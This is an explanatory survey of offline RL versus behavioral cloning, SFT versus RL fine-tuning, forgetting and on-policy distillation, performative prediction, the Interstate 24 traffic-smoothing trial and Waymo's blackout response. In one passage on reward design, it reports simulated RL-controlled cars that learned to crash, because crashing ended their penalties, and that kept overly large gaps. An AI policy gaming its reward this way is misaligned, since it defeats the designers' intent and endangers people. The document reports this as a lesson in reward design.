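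A clone copies Ann half the time and Ben half the time in each state, so it averages 6 points. Cloning only the best drives doesn't help, because the totals are equal. Offline RL usually estimates each action's *Q-value*, the total reward that follows if the policy acts well afterwards. Stopping gently at the light is worth 5 and braking late is worth 1. Taking the bend smoothly is therefore worth 5 + 5 = 10, and cutting it is worth 1 + 5 = 6. The policy combines Ann's bend with Ben's stop, which researchers call *stitching*, and scores more than any drive in the log.

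The method can go wrong on actions that nobody recorded. If the network guesses that racing through the bend is worth 12, the policy will race, and no new drive will correct the guess. Conservative methods therefore subtract a penalty $b(s,a)$, which is larger for actions that are rare in the log:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyzed when such methods do better than cloning. They do no better if the log comes from a perfect expert and the task has no special structure. Both approaches then fail in states missing from the log, and no offline method can do better in the worst case.

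Offline RL can outperform behavioral cloning when only a few states are *critical*, meaning that few actions there lead to a good result. In a wide tunnel, almost any heading will do. Offline RL can learn this from the rewards, while behavioral cloning still trains the policy to match the expert's exact choices. At a narrow doorway, the two methods do equally well. Offline RL also has an advantage if the starting states change after the data is recorded, or if the log contains mistakes as well as good driving.

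Kumar and colleagues tested this with CQL, a conservative method, on simulated mazes and robot tasks. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the tasks, and each method used the same expert log.

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53 | 21 | 56 |
| Medium maze, more varied starts in the log | 55 | 19 | 67 |
| Large maze | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm: open, then grasp | 33 | 23 | 52 |
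| Robot arm: close, open, then grasp | 17 | 20 | 50 |
| Robot hand: open a door | 86 | 70 | 79 |

Without tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on nine of the eleven tasks in the full set. After tuning, which required no new interaction, it did better than cloning on eight, though several of the differences were within the variation between runs. Using the rewards therefore helped, but less reliably than one might expect from the theory.

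On three robot-arm tasks in the study, CQL trained on logs from a deliberately noisy expert succeeded 86 to 92 percent of the time, while behavioral cloning on equally large logs from a clean expert succeeded 15 to 33 percent of the time. This result is harder to interpret because the comparison changes both the data and the objective. In a small grid world where both methods received the same noisy log, offline RL still did much better than cloning, which suggests that rewards matter most when a log mixes good and bad behavior.

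Later work mostly agrees. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) describes offline RL as better suited to large logs of mixed quality than to robot demonstrations, where successful examples are easier to collect. It adds that penalties like CQL's can make value estimates too pessimistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats behavior cloning as the baseline. If an elaborate offline method can't beat it, either the log holds too little information or the value estimates have overfitted.

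### Imitating lucky outcomes

Supervised learning alone can also make use of rewards. In *return-conditioned supervised learning*, a network receives the state and the total reward of the recorded drive, and learns to predict the driver's action. When using the trained network, engineers input a high total, and the network outputs the kind of action that accompanied such totals in the log. The Decision Transformer works this way.

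*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that conditioning a policy on a target return fails when luck affects the outcome. Suppose road A always earns 0.9, and road B earns 1 on one trip in ten and 0 on the others. Every recorded trip that earned 1 used road B, so a policy given a target of 1 always takes B and averages 0.1.

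Asking for 0.9 would fix that case, but sometimes no request works. Suppose one route gets the car there on time on 90 percent of trips and another on 10 percent. If 90 of 100 recorded trips used the worse route, the data contain nine on-time trips for each route. A policy asked to be on time therefore picks each route half the time and succeeds on 50 percent of trips, although always taking the better route would succeed on 90 percent. A Q-value avoids this mistake because it also averages over the late trips.

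Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method can find the best policy if the environment is deterministic and the log contains enough drives with the requested total. They also show that it can't stitch in general. In the example of Ann and Ben, a request for 10 points matches nothing in the log, and a request for 6 matches both drives equally. Even without randomness, the method can need too much data. In one example with four states and $H$ steps, it needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recorded runs, or about ten billion for 20 steps.

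The outcome of a driving decision often depends on luck. Overtaking on a blind bend goes well if nobody happens to be coming, so a network that learns which actions preceded the fastest trips may learn to overtake there. What the network learns therefore depends on how the objective uses the rewards, as well as on whether the log includes them.

### Changing the rules of a card game

With language models, researchers can make a different comparison by training copies of one model in several ways. A *language model* is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for driving, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text and then *fine-tune* it for particular tasks. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is behavior cloning on example answers. In RL fine-tuning, the model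 writes its own answers to a *prompt* (the instructions and question), and the reward usually comes from a program that checks them.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that combined the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It chose among compass directions in training and among turns such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

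The researchers also changed what the model saw. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it in cities around the world. Both methods started from the same partly trained model and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates in percent, except for navigation with new commands, where it gives the percentage of correct steps.

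| Change after training | Input | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card values | Text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values | Images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New navigation commands | Text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New navigation commands | Images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card color | Images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | Images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

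The direction of the results is consistent, but the paper's title slightly overstates them. With new card values, the RL model still failed about 85 percent of the time, and it outperformed the SFT model partly because the SFT model's performance declined.

RL also depended on supervised learning. Every RL run on the card game failed without a round of SFT first, because the original model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. If SFT went on for too long, RL could not restore performance under the new rules. This warm-up confounds comparisons of SFT and RL, because the choice of warm-up examples can affect how well a model generalizes after RL. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) gave models the same RL training after different supervised warm-ups. On types of problem missing from the warm-up, the share of problems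 solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for a model whose warm-up examples were more varied.

The RL models also received messages from the checker and could revise their answers, so the comparison changes the reward, the source of the answers and the feedback at once. With ten attempts, RL training improved the score under the new card values by 6 points, but with a single attempt by only 0.5.

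### Better examples for the supervised model

The rule in the prompt never changed during training, so the model could ignore it and still succeed. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first reproduced the collapse with an SFT model that solved 98 percent of ordinary puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

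They then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the model by the old names. It solved 93 percent of the puzzles, so it could still play but no longer followed the instructions. Early in training it had followed new instructions fairly well, so the failure looks partly like forgetting.

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave the moves different random names in each training example, and they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table gives the percentage of Sokoban puzzles solved by versions of Qwen, one of the two models they used.

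| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL after a short warm-up | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varying the names fixed the problem with instructions, and adding reasoning helped with harder puzzles. With both changes, SFT beat RL on nearly every test in the two games. This is good evidence that the supervised objective does not by itself cause memorization.

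This result is weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because the supervised model learned from worked reasoning produced by another model, which Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on the same games. Xiaomi's camera network similarly copied DriveRL. The RL baseline in Sokoban was also unusual, because it was rewarded for matching a search program's moves instead of for solving puzzles.

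Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out another way earlier comparisons were unfair. RL typically samples several answers to each question, eight in their case, while SFT often trains on only one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per question did worse.

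Training with SFT on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had found, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number sampled during RL, closed the rest. Incorrect answers may help because many of their intermediate steps are sound. The larger datasets also contained more of the rarer solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other tasks.

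The best mixture did better than RL, but 90 percent of it came from the RL-trained model. The scores also partly measure answer format. On one multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 10 percent, the original model scored 9 percent, the RL model scored 46 percent, and a model trained on a stronger teacher's answers scored 1 percent. A score that far below guessing suggests that the grading program could not read most of that model's answers.

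Researchers still disagree about how much the objective matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that generalization depends on the data, the model and the optimization, and notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) attributes memorization to the objective, because the SFT models in that experiment memorized even when their examples contained errors. It cites a test in which ordinary SFT lowered a model's score on competition mathematics from 6.7 to 2.5 percent, while a modified loss that gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability raised it to 8.6 percent. Software bugs may also explain some disagreements. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that bugs in training software explained some published improvements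 over the usual sequence of SFT and then RL.

### What a model forgets while it learns

Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used RL and SFT to fine-tune a language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, measured how well each still did on unrelated tasks, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old skills. RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss on the unrelated ones, while SFT reached similar scores only by forgetting more.

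Their explanation is that RL changes the model less. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when every answer has the same probability under both models and grows as those probabilities diverge. In a small experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct.

Suppose the original network sees a 4 and answers with an even digit 75 percent of the time, usually "4", and with "0" only 1 percent of the time. The closest policy that is always right keeps the even answers in their old proportions, and its KL divergence from the original is $\ln(1/0.75) \approx 0.29$. If a supervised dataset labels every even digit "0", the divergence rises to $\ln(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$. RL tends toward the closer solution because it raises the probability of correct answers the network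 already gives.

In this small experiment, the KL divergence of the original from the new model explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 percent in language models. The reverse order, used in the example above, explained 93 percent in the small experiment. When the researchers gave SFT the closest correct labels, it forgot even less than RL.

The most informative experiment separated two features of RL. An RL model learns from its own answers, and it also learns from wrong answers, which it makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

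- ordinary RL, with the model's own right and wrong answers
- training on only the model's own correct answers
- ordinary SFT, with correct answers from an outside source
- a method that uses right and wrong answers from outside sources

Both methods that trained on the model's own answers caused little forgetting, while both that used outside answers caused more. Training only on the model's own correct answers is supervised learning with constantly refreshed data, so the advantage came from the on-policy data, not the RL objective. The reward still mattered because it determined which answers were correct.

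Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with other models. When they trained a model throughout on correct answers it had written before training began, it still forgot more than with RL. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the questions reduced forgetting substantially. So it seems to matter that the data come from a recent version of the model, not only that the model wrote them.

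This fits the KL explanation somewhat poorly, since the original model's correct answers are sampled from the solution closest to that model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with the explanation more directly, in which an RL model kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. It attributes much of the reported forgetting to the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and to the number of examples per update. On a tool-use task, reducing both lowered SFT's score on the new task by 1 percentage point but preserved 9 more points on earlier abilities. When Joshi and colleagues repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget most, but with different settings,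 SFT matched RL on the new task and lost almost nothing elsewhere.

This shows that a model can learn from outside answers without serious forgetting, so on-policy data aren't necessary. It does not settle the dispute with *RL's Razor*, because that paper had already compared many settings for each method, and Joshi and colleagues did not repeat its experiments. On-policy data could still make good results easier to reach.

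RL doesn't prevent forgetting completely either. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines models that stop solving problems they had solved earlier in the same RL run. Adding supervised training on past successes reduced lasting forgetting in seven of eight settings.

### A teacher that grades the student's own answers

*On-policy distillation* combines on-policy data with a supervised target. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The method resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert, and it needs no reward. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ that the student $\pi$ wrote, a common loss is

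$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. If on-policy data were enough to prevent forgetting, the choice of teacher should make little difference.

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models. They trained one copy of each model on mathematics with SFT and another with RL, then used each trained copy as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the models. "Other" covers seven tests of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

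| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: math | Qwen2.5-7B: other | Qwen3-8B: math | Qwen3-8B: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.8 | −4.5 | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| RL | +6.5 | +0.2 | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from the SFT copy | +2.2 | −2.7 | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| Distillation from the RL copy | +6.2 | −0.2 | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from a larger model (Qwen3-14B) | −0.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 |

All the students trained on their own answers, but those taught by the RL copies learned mathematics and forgot little, while those taught by the SFT copies forgot much more. On-policy data are therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, and the teacher's targets also matter. Xu and colleagues suggest that SFT teachers pass on general writing habits, learned from their example answers, that affect unrelated tasks, while RL teachers pass on preferences more specific to mathematics.

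The larger model was a surprisingly poor teacher. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, found the same on 172 programming problems. When the teacher was a copy of the student that had already improved through RL, the student's average score rose from 7.1 to 13.6 out of 100. When the teacher was either of two stronger models, the score ended below 4. The RL-trained copy gave higher probabilities to the student's own choices, so its corrections were presumably easier to follow. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found its highest-scoring teacher the least effective, but concludes that the easiest teacher to copy isn't always the best, because the teacher's probabilities also have to distinguish the student's good answers from its bad ones.

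The loss function has an effect too. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reversed the order of the two models in the KL divergence, and students of both sizes then lost some of their earlier abilities. The formula above penalizes a student for giving answers to which the teacher assigns low probability, while the reversed version, like SFT, penalizes it for assigning low probability to answers that are likely under the teacher.

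Practice also does little to teach a model new facts, which it may need when conditions change. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used artificial tasks that required either a new procedure or new facts. Student models got more than 95 percent of answers right when they needed the new procedure, but no more than about 30 percent when they needed facts they didn't know. The teacher gave the correct digits a high probability, but the students could not identify them among several candidates. Such facts have to come from outside, in the training examples or the prompt.

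Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with a form of on-policy distillation that needs no separate teacher. A copy of the model is given an example answer and scores the outputs of a student that is not given it. This method worked well over a wider range of settings than SFT, but the two performed similarly after careful tuning. Both caused forgetting when the settings were poorly chosen.

### What remains confounded

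None of these designs separates the ingredients completely.

| Comparison | Main difference between the methods | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RL and cloning on one expert log (Kumar and colleagues) | Whether training uses the rewards | Tuning; the choice of offline RL method |
| SFT and RL on one language model (Chu and colleagues) | The whole training method | Reward, on-policy answers and checker feedback change together |
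| SFT with better data, and RL (Lin and colleagues; Hou and colleagues) | Training method, with richer data for SFT | Many of the examples came from RL-trained models |
| Own answers and outside answers (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Who wrote the training answers | Learning rate; a checker selected the correct answers |
| Distillation from different teachers (Xu and colleagues) | The teacher's preferences | Teachers also differ in how close they are to the student |

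On-policy data explain part of RL's advantage in these experiments, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping old abilities. Rewards help separate good behavior from bad in a mixed log, and training with them can produce good examples for supervised learning to copy. Most of the supervised models that matched RL depended on such examples, so they don't show that a team could have avoided RL entirely.

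Continued learning is the least tested ingredient. All of these models had fixed parameters during their tests, including the RL models that coped with new card values and new cities. In the closest test, Joshi and colleagues trained a model on science questions and then on tool use. With a suitable learning rate, the model trained with SFT learned the second task and retained the first, about as well as with on-policy distillation. But the researchers decided when the task changed and supplied new examples for it, whereas a policy driving in traffic would have to detect the change and find its own data.

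## Field trials and deployed systems

Field trials include things that simulators leave out, such as real drivers, faulty equipment and unplanned changes. They rarely include a fair comparison, because the same morning can't be repeated with a different controller. Companies run most deployed systems and choose what to publish about them.

### How prediction models age

A model can go stale even if all it does is predict. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used historical records to measure how quickly this happens. They took 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and stock prices, and four standard types of supervised model, including a neural network. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they picked a random date $t_0$, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a time $\Delta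 t$ later. They then compared its mean squared error (MSE) with the error at the time of training:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta t) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta t)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

Model quality declined with age in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, though the severity varied. In some, error rose slowly. Others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. In still others, the typical error barely changed but the spread of errors grew, which a check on average accuracy could miss.

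Vela and colleagues argue that model aging is separate from data drift, partly because two models can age very differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate. But a frozen model's average error can change only if its inputs or the right answers change. The researchers excluded datasets in which the quantity to be predicted changed abruptly, though its relationship to the inputs could still have changed gradually. The results are better evidence that some models tolerate the same drift much better than others.

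One of their hospital examples suggests such a change. They trained a linear model of waiting times on successive three-month windows. Depending on the window, a higher average age among the waiting patients raised the predicted wait, lowered it or had no effect. Some of this may be noise from the short windows, but a hospital that trained the model once would have kept whichever relationship held at the time.

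Retraining is the obvious remedy. Using data from a longer period covers more seasons but also includes more outdated records. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had errors that rose and fell with the seasons and peaked higher than those of a network trained on a full year.

Vela and colleagues list three further requirements: a signal that retraining is due, a reliable automatic procedure, and a constant supply of recent correct answers. Drift in the data is a poor signal, because some models stay accurate despite it. Automatic retraining can fail to converge or cause catastrophic forgetting, and many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid it. The supply of correct answers depends on the task. For a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, the correct answer is available the next day, but for a driving policy trained to copy human drivers, someone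 has to drive the changed road to provide it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The forecasts in that study could not affect the outcomes because the researchers made them from old records, but a published traffic forecast can affect the traffic it predicts. Suppose a highway takes $10 + n/100$ minutes when $n$ cars use it, and 3,000 cars use it every morning, so the trip takes 40 minutes. A navigation app learns this travel time and starts publishing a forecast of $f$ minutes. For every extra minute in the forecast, 50 drivers choose another road, so $n = 3{,}500 - 50f$. Each night the app retrains and uses the latest travel time as its next forecast.

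| Day | Forecast (minutes) | Cars on the highway | Actual time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1,500 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 2,250 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 1,875 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 2,063 | 30.6 |

The first forecast was correct for the old traffic but was off by 15 minutes once drivers had read it. Retraining brings the forecast closer to 30 minutes, the only value that stays accurate after drivers react to it.

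Retraining can also make forecasts worse. If 150 drivers switch for every extra minute in the forecast and $n = 6{,}500 - 150f$, a forecast of 30 is still correct. But a forecast of 32 produces a trip of 27 minutes, which becomes the next forecast and produces a trip of 34.5, and a forecast of 34.5 produces 23.3. The error grows by half every day because the app keeps fitting its latest data. If the app instead published the midpoint between its last forecast and the last travel time, its forecasts would go from 32 to 29.5 to 30.1 and settle at 30.

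Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 as *performative prediction*. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z,\theta)\big]$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, as with the forecast of 30 minutes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes this as a fixed point where predictions match the outcomes of acting on them. The risk formula resembles the RL objective because in both, the data depend on the model or policy in use.

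A forecast can match the outcomes it causes and still be a poor choice. Suppose that announcing a 50 percent chance of a jam leads to jams on half of all days, while announcing a zero percent chance leads to none because drivers relax and leave at different times. Both forecasts match the long-run frequency of jams, but the first has a squared error of 0.25 every day and the second has no error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can satisfy multicalibration, a demanding version of this matching requirement, and still have the highest possible performative risk.

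Old data are little help in finding the better forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a predictive model as a causal intervention. In the highway example, traffic counts from before the app's launch contain no information about how drivers respond to a forecast, however many years they cover. The app has to explore by publishing different forecasts and measuring the results.

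The stable forecast also moves when drivers' responses change, as they can when a second app becomes popular. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* criticizes the field for seeking equilibria and recommends that institutions stay involved instead. The problem also arises in RL. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, cites an extension to RL, where the deployed policy can alter its environment.

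### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Stop-and-go waves can form in dense traffic without an accident or other visible cause. One driver brakes a little too hard, the next brakes harder, and the disturbance travels backward. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research project tested this with 100 cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the RL controller that ran on the project's Nissan Rogues.

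Cloning ordinary drivers would not have helped, because their driving causes the waves. The team trained an imitation policy with DAgger, using a hand-designed controller as the expert. The expert received live traffic data for the road ahead, while the student had only what a car can sense locally. Across ten simulated scenarios, the expert cut energy use by an average of 16.6 percent, and the student cut it by 14.5 percent. The team deployed the RL controller instead, but this result suggests that supervised learning could have worked with a suitable teacher.

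#### From recorded drives to a controller

The RL policy depended on past data too. For an earlier test with four controlled cars, Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, trained a policy on 60 recorded westbound drives on the highway, totaling 772 km and 8.8 hours. An instrumented car had logged its speed, acceleration and the gap to the vehicle in front ten times a second. The 100-car project built its simulator from the same collection of recordings.

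The simulator has one lane. The lead car replays the speeds from a recorded drive, including its slowdowns. The RL-controlled car follows it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. These drivers follow IDM, the car-following formula that also controls traffic in nuPlan and Waymax. The engineers chose IDM settings that make waves grow as they pass from car to car. The policy trains with PPO, and its reward falls when the cars in the group burn more fuel.

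Replay does less harm here than in tests where recorded cars surround the car the policy controls, because the replayed car is in front and drivers rarely respond to the car behind them. The design also meant the engineers didn't have to calibrate a model of the whole highway.

The one-lane simulator leaves out drivers who cut in, which they are more likely to do when the gap is larger. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined this with a related controller that the project did not use in the 100-car trial. They trained it on four recorded drives and tested it on six others, with 4 percent of cars under its control. Average miles per gallon rose by 4 to 20 percent, depending on the drive. When they added lane changes to the test, the range was 6 to 15 percent, although on one drive the gain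 fell from 17 to 8 percent. The controller therefore improved fuel economy on unfamiliar drives, even with lane changes that were missing from its training, but all the drives came from the same highway.

The reward took several attempts to design. The first version penalized fuel use and hard acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash because crashing ended the penalties. They also opened very large gaps to save fuel. A later version counted the fuel used by the whole group and ran for longer, and the crashes stopped. The policy still kept the largest gap allowed, so another version added a small penalty for large gaps.

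#### What the cars could sense

The final policy did not observe the distance to the car in front or that car's speed. The team had removed this information so that the controller would work on more types of vehicle. Its inputs were:

- the car's own speed and recent acceleration
- whether there was a vehicle within about 80 meters ahead
- the current settings of the car's adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down for traffic
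- a target speed and a maximum following gap from a central server

The RL policy set only the cruise control's speed and one of three following gaps. The manufacturer's cruise control still used its own sensors to keep its distance, so it handled the most immediate reactions to traffic. A human driver steered.

The server also relied on average speeds for stretches of road 500 to 800 meters long, and this data arrived about three minutes late. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the project's overview of the trial, explains that the server set its targets with conventional optimization methods. It also describes a mixed fleet, in which a car's controller could use RL, predictive control or explicit rules. The trial therefore tested the server and these controllers as a combined system.

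The RL controller itself needed two policies. The one trained for congestion did well in simulated jams, but in free-flowing traffic it drove 28 to 34 percent slower than the simulated human drivers. The engineers therefore used it only below 60 mph (97 km/h) and switched to the second policy above that speed. In simulation, the combination raised miles per gallon by about 3 percent at a bottleneck and by 21 to 30 percent in a strong stop-and-go wave, but had no effect in free-flowing traffic.

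#### What the cameras showed

The schedule changed from day to day, partly because of faults that no simulation had included.

| Day | Main fleet | Notable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 cars with standard cruise control | RL test cars received only default target speeds |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars with RL | Server offline for about ten minutes; some eastbound cars treated as westbound |
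| Thursday | More than 80 cars with RL | Server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 cars with RL | None listed |

The engineers fixed these faults between runs, for example by storing the server's responses in advance. Their daily change log includes new limits on the speed setting but no retraining of the policies.

A row of 276 cameras filmed 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of the highway and produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. These tracks gave speeds and accelerations for all the traffic, including cars outside the trial. Fuel use could not be measured directly in those cars, so it was calculated with a formula based on vehicle type, speed, acceleration and slope.

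Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the traffic would have been like without the controlled cars. They regard comparisons between days as unreliable because traffic patterns vary so much. They instead rely mainly on comparing vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active controlled car. Vehicles close behind a controlled car had less variable speeds and lower estimated fuel use than vehicles further back. At lower speeds, a measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.2 within 300 meters of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 meters.

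This pattern is consistent with the controllers working, but there are other possible explanations. Cars bunch together in slow traffic, so a vehicle in a jam is likely to be closer to a controlled car than a vehicle in free flow, whatever the controller does. The fuel figures are also rates per unit of time, so a slower car can have a lower rate and still use more fuel per kilometer. For example, a car that travels at 20 m/s and burns 1 gram of fuel a second uses 50 grams per kilometer, while a car that travels at 15 m/s and burns 0.8 grams a second uses 53. Vehicles close behind the controlled cars were slower on average, so a lower rate does not establish that they used less fuel for the trip.

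The team also compared Friday's traffic with Tuesday's and found a smaller range of speeds and accelerations on Friday. They used Tuesday as the baseline without controlled cars, but the weather was bad that day and the schedule lists eight RL test cars. Switching the controllers on and off at random times during the morning would have given a much better comparison.

The small share of controlled cars makes any effect harder to detect. *CIRCLES*, the project's report to the US Department of Energy, puts the share at more than 2 percent of local traffic, while the main simulations assumed 4 percent. In the earlier four-car test, the cars behaved much as they had in simulation, but there was little congestion that day, and Lichtle and colleagues concluded that they needed more days of testing to establish the energy savings.

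Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles* says the initial Tennessee tests showed a reduction in phantom jams, but Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The trial establishes that an RL policy trained on a few hours of recorded driving could run on many ordinary cars in real traffic. It provides much weaker evidence about how much fuel the policy saved, and it did not test how the policy would perform if the highway or its traffic differed substantially from the recordings.

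An RL system also sets speed limits on this highway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes the system and uses the same cameras to study how drivers respond to its warnings.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so their developers have to prepare for a much wider range of situations. Waymo describes how it does this in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company considers replayed traffic insufficient and calls it "open-loop", even though the tested car moves. In its closed-loop simulator, surrounding vehicles react when the car brakes or swerves. Waymo describes this feedback as essential for RL and uses the simulator to look for rare events before its cars meet them on the road.

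Waymo's cars also have a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The checker itself uses AI, including RL techniques. Another program, the Critic, looks for undesirable behavior in the millions of miles the cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

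Waymo therefore does not rely on a policy's training alone. The Interstate 24 team also used a safeguard, limiting the speeds its policies could request. But in describing the checker, Waymo does not say how often it overrides a proposed path. Waymo's account of simulation also does not separate the effect of RL from the effects of recorded driving, detailed maps and the large models that train smaller ones for use in the car. A good safety record for the whole system would not show which of these made it robust.

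On December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars met unfamiliar conditions on a large scale. *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (eWeek, 2025) reported that a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service across the city that evening. Its cars were back on the roads by the next afternoon, Mission Local (2025) reported.

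Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in already congested streets. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

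Suppose the company can answer ten requests for help a minute and normally receives two from its cars. If an outage raises the number to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. Each car may be handling its own junction sensibly, but the fleet blocks the streets because all the cars need help at the same time. A closed-loop test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem.

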